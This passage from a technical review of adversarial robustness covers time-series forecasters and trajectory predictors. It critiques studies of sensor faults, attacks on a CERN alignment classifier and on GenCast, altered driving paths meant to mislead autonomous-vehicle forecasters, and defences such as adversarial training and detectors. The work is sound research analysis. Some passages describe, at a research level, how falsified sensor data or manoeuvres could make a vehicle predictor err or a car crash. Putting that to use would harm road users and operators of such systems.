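$$r=\frac{\text{MSE on faulty histories}}{\text{MSE on clean histories}} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the fault did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate the ratio for each dataset and then average the ratios, so the last column of the table is not the quotient of the two before it.

| Forecaster | Rank on clean data | Clean error | Error with faults | Ratio |
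|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 1 | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 2 | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| iTransformer | 3 | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 11 | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| GRU | 12 | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 13 | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Repeat the last value | 21 | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, have the worst ratios of all 21 forecasters and the largest absolute increases in error. Zhao and colleagues' claim that these models are also the most accurate on clean data holds only for TimesFM, and even TimesFM comes second to N-BEATS by squared error. Chronos and Moirai rank in the middle.

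Across all 21 forecasters, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is −0.544, so more accurate models tended to be less robust. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues measure robustness by the median *relative* increase in error. If two models have clean errors of 0.5 and 1, and both have an error of 80 under a fault, the more accurate model's error has grown 160-fold and the other's 80-fold. When the models are ranked by their average error with faults instead, the correlation with clean accuracy is about +0.05, calculated from the published averages. More accurate models therefore did not have systematically larger or smaller errors under these faults.

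These faults differ from small adversarial changes in both their size and how they are chosen. The rule that repeats the last value has an MSE of 129.5 under faults, so the value it repeats is typically about 11 units from the truth. If the data are in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, an operator would notice such a fault at once. The faults come from preset distributions and are not chosen to harm the model as much as possible. The results therefore describe average behaviour under severe faults, and a small adversarial change could still cause large errors in a model with a ratio of 1.

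Regime changes and spreading sensor errors caused nearly all the damage, including all 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold. Spikes and broken relationships between series raised each model's median error by at most 18%, and the models that were more accurate on clean data mostly remained so on faulty data. The correlation between model rankings on clean and faulty data was 0.93 for spikes and 0.95 for broken relationships, but 0.03 for regime changes and 0.06 for spreading errors.

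The changed-regime test is hard to interpret because the fault gives the history a new trend and cycle, while the true future continues the old ones. A forecaster should follow a real change of this kind, but following this one produces a large error. Some of the fragility of accurate models may therefore be sensitivity that they need when the data are correct. To do well in both cases, a model would have to distinguish false changes from real ones.

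The robustness of the GRU and LSTM, two older designs that process a series step by step, may come from internal functions that level off. These keep the values passed to the output between −1 and 1, so the forecast can't become extreme however extreme the input is. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that these networks smooth out a fault over time. Under either account, the result doesn't favour brittle features or high-dimensional geometry as the explanation for models' failures. Neither is needed to explain failures of this size, because the error of a rule that learns nothing and uses one value per series grew a hundredfold.

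### Smaller sensor faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark with much milder faults. Its eight faults include a drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, noise of up to one standard deviation, a single spike, a frozen sensor and a gap of up to half the history. Except for the gap, each fault affects at most half of the eligible input series. The benchmark averages the error over all severities from none to the maximum, then divides it by the clean error, as Zhao and colleagues do. A model's score is this ratio for the most harmful fault.

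The choice of faults greatly affects the robustness ratios of simple forecasting rules. In this benchmark, repeating the last value had a worst ratio of 1.32 on wind-turbine data, and repeating the last day had a worst ratio of 1.21 on freeway traffic. In *TS-Fault*, similar rules had average ratios of 106 and 166. A robustness ratio therefore depends on the faults at least as much as on the forecaster, and ratios from different benchmarks are not comparable.

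Even mild faults can change which model is best. On freeway traffic data without faults, the transformer PatchTST had the lowest error, 0.453, while the convolutional network ModernTCN had 0.575. But under the fault that raised each model's error most, ModernTCN had a lower error than PatchTST. On Beijing air pollution data, a GRU had the lowest error both with and without faults.

The benchmark also included Chronos-2, a successor to the Chronos model in *TS-Fault*. It had the largest ratios on freeway traffic and electricity-transformer data. On the other two datasets it had the second-lowest ratio, but this is of little use because its clean forecasts there were no better than repeating the last value.

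The worst kind of fault depends partly on what the model has to predict. On the transformer data, missing or frozen readings did the most harm when models forecast all seven series. When Windmann and colleagues kept the same seven inputs but had the models forecast only the oil temperature, faults that altered the values did the most harm to all seven models at a horizon of 96 hours. Both tests used the same number of inputs, so input dimension alone cannot explain which faults a model withstands.

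They also tried several ways to make the models more robust. Adversarial training reduced the worst ratio on the two datasets where noise and other altered values did the most damage, but raised it on freeway traffic, where missing or frozen readings were the main problem. This makes sense because training against small changes can teach a model to ignore faint patterns but cannot restore missing information.

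Reversible instance normalization was less helpful. It rescales each history by its own mean and spread before the forecast and reverses the scaling afterwards. It lowered clean error on the transformer and traffic data but increased fault sensitivity on all four datasets. One plausible reason is that a fault in a few readings changes the mean and spread, which alters every number the network receives.

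None of these faults is selected by a worst-case search, so the benchmark cannot measure adversarial robustness. Windmann and colleagues also warn that the severity levels are standard settings and do not reflect how often the faults occur in any real system.

### Aligning crystals at CERN

A study at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that rescaling can also distort an attack experiment. CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber, but a crystal only does this when it is at almost exactly the right angle. Operators rotate the crystal while two detectors record particle losses. A convolutional network takes a sliding window of these records and classifies the crystal as well aligned, in a misleading position with a weaker effect, or neither.

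Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, based the perturbation limits on noise in real detector signals. The attacker could add a shared disturbance of up to 0.10 standard deviations of each signal, because changes in the beam affect both detectors. Each detector also has its own electronic noise, so the attacker could add up to 0.02 standard deviations to each signal independently. Within these limits, PGD lowered accuracy on 296 test windows from 93.9% to 79.4%. At twice the limits, accuracy fell to 39.2%.

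Before a window reaches the network, software rescales each signal to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and pads the start with zeros to a length of 630. When an attack tool changed these processed numbers directly, the measured robust accuracy was only 9.5%. But many of its adversarial examples could never occur, because they altered the added zeros or had a mean and spread that the rescaling step cannot produce. When Fink and colleagues checked the examples against the real processing steps, robust accuracy was 76.7%.

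The tool's figure is normally an upper bound, but here it was far too low because the attack used perturbations outside the allowed set. The same error can occur in any time-series experiment that attacks rescaled data.

Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on attacked windows. Robust accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the original limits and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the limits. Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window. The brittle-features account predicts some loss of clean accuracy, but the 296 test windows are too few to detect a small loss. The training set was also small, so the attacked windows may have helped simply by providing more data.

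The study did not test random noise within the same limits. Such a test would show how often errors are likely in normal operation, rather than under the worst combination of disturbances an optimiser can find. Comparing the two results would also show whether small effects add up across hundreds of readings, as the linear argument predicts.

A persistent error matters more than an error in a single window, because operators watch how the classification changes as the crystal turns. Fink and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial sequences, in which one altered record makes the network misclassify many successive windows. Because the windows overlap, each reading must keep the same altered value in every window that contains it. They optimised a single disturbance over windows 190 to 205 of one recorded scan. The network had correctly classified these windows as good alignment, but after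 the attack it consistently classified them as the misleading position. An operator might then miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan.

The requirement that each reading have a single value is much less of an obstacle here than for an attack on the two-position rule. If a window holds 600 readings, the first and last of 16 successive windows share 585 of them, so a disturbance that fools the first window is likely to fool the rest. The demonstration covers one scan and shows that such sequences are possible, but Fink and colleagues did not measure how common they are.

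### Falsified weather observations

Weather forecasting has a similar problem on a much larger scale, because the data come from many separate organisations and instruments. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund and colleagues (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that outperforms the best traditional system for medium-range forecasts. GenCast predicts the weather one step at a time, producing each step by gradually removing noise from a random field. To get a gradient, an attacker has to follow the calculation through all these stages. Imgrund and colleagues approximated this calculation with a shorter series of progressively smaller noise levels, which also made the search more stable.

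In tests across many places and periods, the attack could mislead the forecasts through subtle changes to measurements. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) summarises the required change as equivalent to tampering with a single weather satellite. This measure is more useful than a norm because it describes what an attacker would have to control.

The attack is a security risk whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that GenCast is more sensitive than it should be. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in the input can greatly change even an accurate model's forecast. A geometric explanation is also possible because GenCast reads a very large number of values, and GenCast may have learned brittle patterns from past weather. We can't distinguish these causes from the attack alone.

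One test would be to give the same falsified measurements to a traditional forecasting system based on physical equations. If its forecast changed in the same way, the sensitivity would probably come from the atmosphere. If only GenCast's forecast changed, the attack would have exploited a flaw in the learned model. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* also uses GenCast, but looks for changes that correspond to physically plausible states of the atmosphere and tries to avoid those that only exploit errors in the model.

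## Attack experiments on trajectory predictors

An automated vehicle tracks nearby road users, forecasts their paths from their recent positions and plans its own route to avoid them. Another driver can therefore change the forecaster's input just by driving a little differently. An attacker could also falsify the recorded positions by tampering with the sensors or the tracking software.

An attacker can alter a trajectory predictor's input by driving differently or by tampering with the recorded data. The two attacks need different tests, because only a change in real driving can change the correct forecast. An experiment that treats them alike can count a correct forecast as a failure.

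### The attacks of 2022

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who drives near an automated vehicle. They attacked three forecasting networks, using 100 scenes from each of three traffic datasets. PGD could move each past position of the attacker's car by up to 1 m, too little to take a car from the middle of its lane into the next one. Speed, acceleration and jerk had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data.

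The attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 167% on average. In 62% of attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane width. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, the attack raised ADE by 239% when changes were limited to 1 m, and still raised it by 86% when they were limited to 0.2 m.

The attack was less effective when a single altered path had to spoil every forecast over 3 seconds. ADE on Apolloscape still rose by 142%, but the average sideways error fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m. Even so, in one scene with a limit of 0.5 m, the forecast showed a car cutting in from the next lane when it was driving straight on. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the automated vehicle would have braked at 12 m/s², well beyond the limit for normal driving.

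In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that limits taken from the data are too loose, because the largest acceleration in nuScenes, another urban dataset, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. Instead, they altered the car's acceleration and path curvature within limits based on vehicle dynamics. This raised ADE by 70% to 85% for the networks AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each tested with and without a map.

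Cao and colleagues then passed the attacked forecasts to two planners in 150 simulated scenes. A rule-based planner that revised its route every half second collided in 12 scenes. A planner that optimised its route collided in 7 and left the road in 23. When the planners could not revise their routes for 6 seconds, collisions rose to 26 for the rule-based planner and 10 for the optimising one. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so these counts probably overstate the danger.

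### Futures that the car can no longer reach

Both studies compared the altered forecast with the future in the original recording. In May 2025, Schumann and colleagues pointed out that this comparison is flawed because the car may be unable to reach that future from its altered past, as their left-turn example illustrates.

Suppose an attack alters the 1.5 s of a car's recorded past so that the car speeds up gently, ending 0.75 m further ahead and 1 m/s faster than in the original recording. This change stays within a 1 m limit. If the car then keeps its new speed, a perfect forecast of its next 6 s differs from the original recording by 4 m on average. The attacks of Cao and colleagues raised ADE by only 1.3 to 1.6 m, so correct forecasts of the altered motion could in principle explain the whole increase.

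One variant of their attack avoids the problem by returning the car to its original position, heading and speed at the last recorded moment, so the recorded future remains possible. In this variant, ADE rose by only 15% to 32%. The smaller increase may be partly because the variant also stops the attacker from changing the latest position, which often matters most to a forecast.

Schumann and colleagues repaired the test with the limits on driving described earlier, which cover the future as well as the past. Their attack changes acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. It also adds a penalty of the form

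$$-\ln(d_{\max}-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original path and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 m. The penalty grows without bound as $d$ approaches the limit, which keeps the car in its lane and close to its original manoeuvre.

The experiments tested Trajectron++ on L-GAP, a set of left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. Each forecast covered 1.2 s. The table gives averages over all the turns for attacks designed to maximise average displacement error (ADE).

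| What the attack changes | ADE | Acceleration in the altered past | Largest shift of a past position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0 m |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

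No car can drive the paths in the second and third rows, which require more than five times the acceleration of gravity. These results could still apply to tampered data, but a simple acceleration filter would catch such an attack.

The last row, where a realistic attack about doubles the error, understates the vulnerability because the search was weak. It shifted the car by an average of at most 0.15 m, although the limit was 0.9 m. Under the same constraints, an attack aimed at the error in the final position produced an ADE of 0.581 m. An attack aimed directly at ADE should have found at least that much, so a realistic attack can still increase the measured error at least fivefold.

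Some of that increase may still be justified. The constraint on the future limits only sideways distance, so the car may run ahead of or behind its original timing, but the published ADE formula still compares the prediction with the recorded future. A car that starts the forecast period 0.2 m/s faster is on average 0.13 m ahead over the next 1.2 s, about the difference between 0.115 m and 0.250 m.

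Schumann and colleagues also tested an attacker who wants to crash into the automated vehicle while the forecast shows a safe turn. More than 70% of the altered paths led to a collision. In the version of the attack that changes acceleration and curvature, past positions moved by no more than about 0.07 m on average, and the forecasts hardly changed. This is a serious danger, but it is weak evidence that the model is fragile, because two drivers with almost the same past can choose different futures, and no forecaster can tell from the past alone which one intends to crash.

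Attackers do not need to know a model's weights. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used only yes-or-no answers about whether an altered path had pushed the forecast error past a chosen threshold. On nuScenes and Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. This study also compared forecasts with the original recorded future without checking that the car could still reach it from the altered path, so part of the increase may come from forecasts that responded correctly to the change.

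### Two forecasters on the same roads

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied the repaired attack to two models on two datasets. One model was again Trajectron++, which predicts a vehicle's future controls and computes its positions from them. The other was ADAPT, a 2023 model that can forecast everyone in a scene at once. The datasets were L-GAP and rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. In the rounD scenario, the attacker tries to enter the roundabout in front of the automated vehicle. The table gives the ADE without defence.

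| Dataset and model | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 5.562 m | 6.335 m |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.537 m | 0.655 m | 0.654 m | 0.747 m |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.473 m | 0.663 m | 0.844 m | 2.057 m |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.169 m | 1.867 m | 2.262 m | 2.952 m |

On rounD, changes of at most 0.25 m multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43, while ADAPT's error rose by only 22%. On L-GAP the order reverses: the same limit raised the error of Trajectron++ by 40% and that of ADAPT by 60%. (The clean error of Trajectron++ on L-GAP is four times as large here as in the 2025 experiment, so the figures from the two are not directly comparable.)

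A purely geometric cause would depend only on the data and the perturbation limit, so it would set the same minimum worst-case error for every model. On rounD, this minimum cannot be higher than ADAPT's worst-case error. If that error is close to the measured 0.655 m, nearly all of Trajectron++'s increase to 4.989 m would come from its design or from what it learned, rather than from geometry.

More accurate trajectory predictors are not always more fragile. Trajectron++ was more accurate than ADAPT on both rounD and L-GAP, yet the 0.25 m attack harmed it less than ADAPT on L-GAP. Its accuracy may still explain its greater sensitivity on rounD, where its clean error was less than a quarter of ADAPT's.

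An error of 5 m may mean that the forecast switched to a different manoeuvre, for example from entering the roundabout to waiting. When a vehicle is close to such a decision, even a good forecaster may have to change its prediction a lot in response to a slight change in speed. The published averages do not show how often forecasts switched manoeuvres.

The case against geometry also depends on the attack having worked about equally well on both models, and there is reason to doubt this. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. On rounD, ADAPT's error was 0.655 m at a limit of 0.25 m and 0.654 m at 0.5 m. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does, so the true worst-case error cannot be lower at 0.5 m. The attack therefore underestimated the worst-case error at 0.5 m at least slightly, and possibly by much more.

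ADAPT may also have hidden gradients, or the limits on acceleration and curvature may have stopped the attack before it reached the position limit. Averaging ADAPT's forecasts over copies of clean rounD histories with random position noise of 0.25 m raised its error to 1.504 m, more than any attack did. However, such noise creates jagged paths that the attack could not use.

Attack strength matters just as much in the work of Cao and colleagues. After they corrected the physical limits in Zhang and colleagues' search, it raised AgentFormer's ADE only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m. On that result alone, AgentFormer would have seemed robust, but Cao and colleagues' own search raised the ADE to 3.39 m. Both searches stayed within the curvature limit.

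Training data could explain some of the reversal between the datasets. Because L-GAP is small, Schumann and colleagues also trained the L-GAP models on nuScenes, which contains far more varied traffic. This may have made Trajectron++ less fragile on L-GAP. Chance differences between trained networks may also play a part, since the tables give only one figure for each combination and don't show the spread across training runs.

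Zhang and colleagues found a smaller difference on Apolloscape. Their attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.31 m to 7.11 m and that of FQA, a simpler network, from 2.37 m to 5.64 m. Weak gradients are an unlikely explanation, because a search without gradients did about as well as PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it, while Trajectron++ also uses speeds and accelerations that depend on every position. Some of these errors may be correct responses to a changed movement, but both networks were attacked on the same data under the same limits, and the more accurate one again had the larger error.

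### Attacks that transfer between forecasters

A simple check on the attack would be to run ADAPT on the rounD histories altered in the attack on Trajectron++. According to Schumann and colleagues' 2026 paper, attacks transfer remarkably well between models trained on similar data. The paper cites their own earlier attack experiments and *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), which presents a platform for testing trajectory models under identical conditions. If attacks transfer between these two models, the histories that raised Trajectron++'s error to 4.989 m should push ADAPT's error well above 0.655 m. If they do not, ADAPT's apparent robustness becomes more credible.

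Zhang and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between three networks trained on Apolloscape. They divided the target network's error by the error on the network that the attack was built for, and averaged this ratio over six error measures. About 90% of the transferred paths raised the target network's error, but the size of the increase varied widely.

| Target network | Attack built for Trajectron++ | Attack built for GRIP++ | Attack built for FQA |
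|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | – | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| GRIP++ | 39.5% | – | 42.8% |
| FQA | 64.7% | 60.8% | – |

These scores overstate transfer because they include the error the target model makes without any attack. Based on the published averages, an attack transferred from FQA to Trajectron++ would score roughly 8% even if it added no error, which is about half of the reported 16.5%. Cao and colleagues used a better measure that counts only the increase in error, and found transfer rates of at least 77% between versions of the same network with and without a map. Attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

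When attacks transfer between image classifiers, it suggests that the networks share brittle features or arrange their features in similar ways. Transfer between trajectory predictors may have a simpler explanation. Every accurate predictor has to extrapolate from a car's latest movements, so changing those movements will shift all their forecasts in roughly the same direction, even if none of the models has a flaw. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence of brittle features in trajectory predictors than in image classifiers.

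Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the altered histories to a rule that only continues the car's last movement. If the rule's forecast shifts as much as the networks' forecasts, the attack mostly exploits extrapolation. If only the networks' forecasts shift, the attack exploits something they learned from the data.

### What a dozen input numbers imply

On Apolloscape, a car's recorded past is six positions, or 12 numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scenes, the error under attack stayed about the same. So most of the vulnerability comes from how the predictors respond to those 12 numbers and the speeds and headings computed from them.

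Twelve readings are too few for concentration of measure to explain the attacks. The linear argument also explains little, because the worst change to a weighted sum of 12 readings shifts the sum at most about 3.5 times as much as random noise of the same size. A large error must therefore come mainly from a steep response to a few readings, which extrapolation over a long period produces.

Low dimension also makes it easier to strengthen weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their gradient-free search to the small number of values it had to explore. The same kind of search could test whether ADAPT is as robust on rounD as it seems.

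Codimension, the number of inputs minus the dimension of the real data, may still matter. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial paths change acceleration far more often than ordinary ones. In the 2025 experiment on L-GAP, the ADE fell from 4.045 m to 1.030 m when the attack changed acceleration and curvature instead of changing positions freely, although the largest shifts were about the same size. Much of the harm thus came from paths that no car drives and that training data rarely contain. This fits the earlier proof by Melamed and colleagues about directions in which the training data never vary. However, a simple extrapolation rule, which involves no training, also reacts strongly to a zigzag.

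Brittle features can occur even in inputs with few dimensions, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed. For example, a slight drift to the left may predict a left turn well in ordinary traffic, but a driver who plans to go straight can easily fake it. A model that ignored the drift would be safer from this trick but slower to recognise real turns.

A network with a short input can still have superposition, which concerns the dimensions inside the network. But the attack in the earlier example nudged 1,000 features separately. An attacker who can change only 12 numbers cannot control that many features independently, so their interference should be harder to exploit. None of these attack studies measured how much a forecaster's features overlap.

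## Trials of adversarial training and detection for sequence models

The main explanations of adversarial examples imply different results when researchers train a forecaster on attacked histories. If the forecaster relies on brittle features, this training should reduce its accuracy on clean histories. If geometry limits robustness, the error under attack should stop falling at about the same level whatever the training method. If ordinary training is at fault, better training should greatly reduce the error under attack with little loss of accuracy on clean histories.

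When adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data, the drop is weaker evidence of brittle features in a forecaster than in a classifier, because a forecaster that learns to ignore small changes in its input also misses small changes that are real.

### Better adversarial training for trajectories

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted adversarial training to networks that predict several possible paths for each car. Everyone who wrote the attack study *AdvDO* also worked on this paper.

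Such a network draws a random code for each path it predicts. This randomness makes the gradient unreliable, so PGD finds only weak attacks during training, and the network learns to resist only those. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the code at its most likely value when computing attacks.

The network may also learn to ignore the history. In one experiment, a network learned to draw the rest of an MNIST digit from its top-left quarter. After training on adversarially altered quarters, it drew the same digit for a given random code, whichever quarter it received. To prevent this, the researchers train on clean histories as well and penalise any change that an attack causes in the network's internal summary of the history. They also add realistic paths, generated by a model of how cars move, to the training data.

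The table shows the effect of each step on a small version of the AgentFormer network. The attack could change each past coordinate by up to 0.5 m. The error is the average displacement error (ADE) of the closest of five predicted paths.

| Training | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 m | 6.86 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 m | 5.44 m |
| With the random code fixed during attacks | 2.61 m | 3.88 m |
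| And a penalty on internal changes | 2.29 m | 3.76 m |
| And clean histories | 2.23 m | 3.71 m |
| And generated paths | 2.14 m | 3.69 m |

Plain adversarial training raised the error on clean data by 34%, while the full method raised it by only 4% and had a lower error under attack. If the network had lost accuracy because it stopped using brittle features, the more robust network should have lost more. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the training method.

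Results for the full-size AgentFormer are evidence against a tight geometric limit. When the attack could change coordinates by up to 1 m, the ordinary network's error was 8.57 m. Six other defences, including plain adversarial training, left an error of between 6.62 m and 7.59 m, but the full method reduced it to 2.86 m. On clean inputs, the full method's error was 1.95 m, compared with 1.86 m for the ordinary network. In simulations with a route planner, attacks caused 10 collisions for the ordinary network and none for the full method.

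These results may be too favourable. When the attack limit doubled from 0.5 m to 1 m, the ordinary network's error rose from 5.09 m to 8.57 m, but the error with the full method rose only from 2.73 m to 2.86 m. The network may be that robust, or PGD may fail to find the most harmful changes. A search without gradients would help show which explanation is right. The main comparison also lacks an ordinarily trained network that used the same generated paths, so the true loss of clean accuracy may be greater than 4% or 5%.

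The perturbation set is a more serious problem. The experiments use nuScenes, which gives positions every half second. At that interval, a zigzag of 1 m to either side changes the acceleration by 16 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve. Cao and colleagues describe an attacker who drives the altered path, but some of their training may only teach the network to ignore paths that nobody could drive. They also train it to predict the future that followed the original path, which can be wrong if the car actually drove the altered one.

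In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested three attacks: one that maximises the ADE, one that pushes the forecast sideways and one that pushes it along the direction of travel. Without a defence, the first attack raised the ADE of the network LaneGCN from 1.32 m to 5.17 m and that of Trajectron++ from 2.69 m to 6.81 m.

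The defence adds an internal layer with separate parts for different aspects of driving, such as whether the car is going straight, moving left or moving right, and the time gap to the car in front. If an attack changes the direction, for example from "straight" to "left", that example gets extra weight in training. The network therefore learns to predict the correct manoeuvre before it refines the exact path.

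Jiao and colleagues report that the method reduces the effect of attacks by up to 73% and also helps against kinds of attack not used in training. The 73% is a best case, so it does not show the typical gain. They also keep the original future as the right answer because they consider the changes very small. But a real turn also begins with a small change, so a test of this defence should report the error on unattacked turns separately.

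### A 10% gain that depends on the measure

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas tried adversarial training on Spacetime, a forecaster that carries a hidden state forward from one reading to the next. The task was to predict one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

In most of the attacks, an alarm rather than a norm limits the attacker, who keeps changing the history until one more step would set off a detector. One detector is a small network that compresses and rebuilds the readings, then raises an alarm if the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. The other compares readings with earlier forecasts. An alarm threshold is easier to justify than a norm because the operator can choose it according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

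The table compares three forecasters, each trained and tested against a different kind of attack. Before this training, the clean error was 48.18.

| Limit on the attack | Clean error | Size of attack (L2) | Attacked error | Attacked error divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding detector | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-comparison detector | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
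| Fixed limit on the change | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas report that training against a detector can reduce adversarial error by up to 10%, from 0.39 to 0.35 in the last column. The attacked error was higher with the rebuilding detector because the attack was larger.

Dividing the error by the size of the attack still leaves the comparison unfair. Each attacked error includes an error of about 46 that the forecaster makes without any attack, and this part adds less to the ratio when the attack is larger. Subtracting this clean error first gives ratios of 0.28 for the rebuilding detector and 0.27 for the fixed limit, so the advantage disappears. A better test would attack all three forecasters within the same limits.

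The results for three other datasets, all with the rebuilding detector, are easier to interpret:

| Dataset | Clean error before | Attacked error before | Clean error after | Attacked error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

Adversarial training clearly reduced the harm from attacks only on the traffic data, where it also raised the clean error by about 6%. On river flow, the clean and attacked errors both fell, but the attack added 2.75 to the error after training, compared with 1.44 before. On births, the attack had almost no effect before or after training. The lower attacked errors on these two datasets therefore come from better forecasts in general, which extra training on clean data might also have produced.

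### When simple scaling beats a gradient attack

Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. The attacker multiplies the whole history by a constant. Spacetime responds almost linearly, so its forecast grows by about the same factor. If the future readings form a vector $y$ and the alarm sounds when the forecast error exceeds $\delta$, the attacker can multiply the history by up to about

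$$1+\frac{\delta}{\|y\|_2}.$$

If the customer will use 700 kW in each of the next 12 hours, the L2 length of $y$ is about 2,425, and an alarm threshold of 400 allows a factor of about 1.16. The attacker has to estimate the future readings, but an accurate forecast is enough.

According to the paper, this scaling attack causes at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. On river flow, the error was 12.43 with scaling and 8.89 with PGD. On births, the errors were 922.4 and 379.5, respectively.

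These figures are mainly a reason for caution about the PGD test. Each PGD step in this study changes the history by a fixed L2 length. In one comparison, the step length was 0.00001, so even 1,000 steps could change the history by at most 0.01 in total. Such a search may stop long before it reaches a harmful change.

On the births data, PGD raised the forecaster's error by only 0.4 from a clean error of 379.1, while simple scaling more than doubled it. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have wrongly called the forecaster almost perfectly robust. On river flow, the error under PGD was lower than the clean error of 10.62, so either the search failed or the two averages cover different samples.

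Evaluators testing a defence should vary the attack's step size and increase the number of steps until the error stops rising. They should also try attacks that do not use gradients.

### Detecting and repairing altered histories

A detector leaves the forecaster unchanged and rejects suspicious histories. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) built one for large pretrained forecasters, which accept histories of different lengths. One version splits a history of 480 readings into odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, runs the forecaster on each half, and calculates the correlation between the two forecasts.

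The detector compares the forecasts made from two halves of a history. These forecasts are similar when the history is ordinary. An attack optimised for the full history tends to affect the halves differently, which makes their forecasts diverge. The detector doesn't need examples of attacks because its alarm threshold comes from clean data alone.

On regional electricity data, PGD raised the mean absolute error of TimesFM from 0.257 to 0.665. The detector missed 1% of these attacked histories and rejected 3.9% of clean ones. In the main tests, which covered three forecasters and a gradient-free attack, it missed up to 8.7% of attacked histories and rejected up to 7.2% of clean ones. Some of the missed attacks were harmless, but one raised the error from 0.406 to 1.245.

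False alarms matter more in deployment than in a test where half the histories are attacked. If an attacker alters 1 history in 1,000, a detector that rejects 3.9% of clean histories raises about 39 false alarms for each real attack.

A detector must also withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. Ma and colleagues argue that such an attacker could not predict how the defender will select readings. But they tested this claim with an attack that changes only 40% of the readings and is not designed to keep the forecasts similar.

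The scaling attack would probably evade this detector without modification. Multiplying a history by 1.16 scales every selection of its readings by the same factor. If the forecaster responds in proportion, all the forecasts grow by 16% and the correlation between them stays the same, whichever readings the detector randomly selects.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, combine six detectors that use different evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, and the forecaster's error on the latest part of the history. A coordinating network uses them to accept or reject the history. The best version had an F1 score of at least 0.92 across three electricity datasets and two kinds of attack, but others scored as low as 0.78. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found. Rejecting every history would score 0.67 when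 half of them are attacked, so 0.78 is a weak result.

The system repairs rejected histories by separating slow movements from fast ones and shrinking the fast ones. It uses a similar clean history from the same customer to determine how much to shrink them. On one regional dataset, repair reduced the squared difference from the clean-history forecasts by 50% for the forecaster Time-LLM, but by only 10% for TimesFM.

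The attacks in this test changed the histories a lot. The altered histories had an average relative squared error of 2.42 before repair and 1.58 after it. A flat line at the clean history's mean would have an error of 1, so even the repaired histories were, on average, further from the clean ones than a flat line. A few almost constant histories may have inflated these averages, but changes this large should be easier to detect than small ones.

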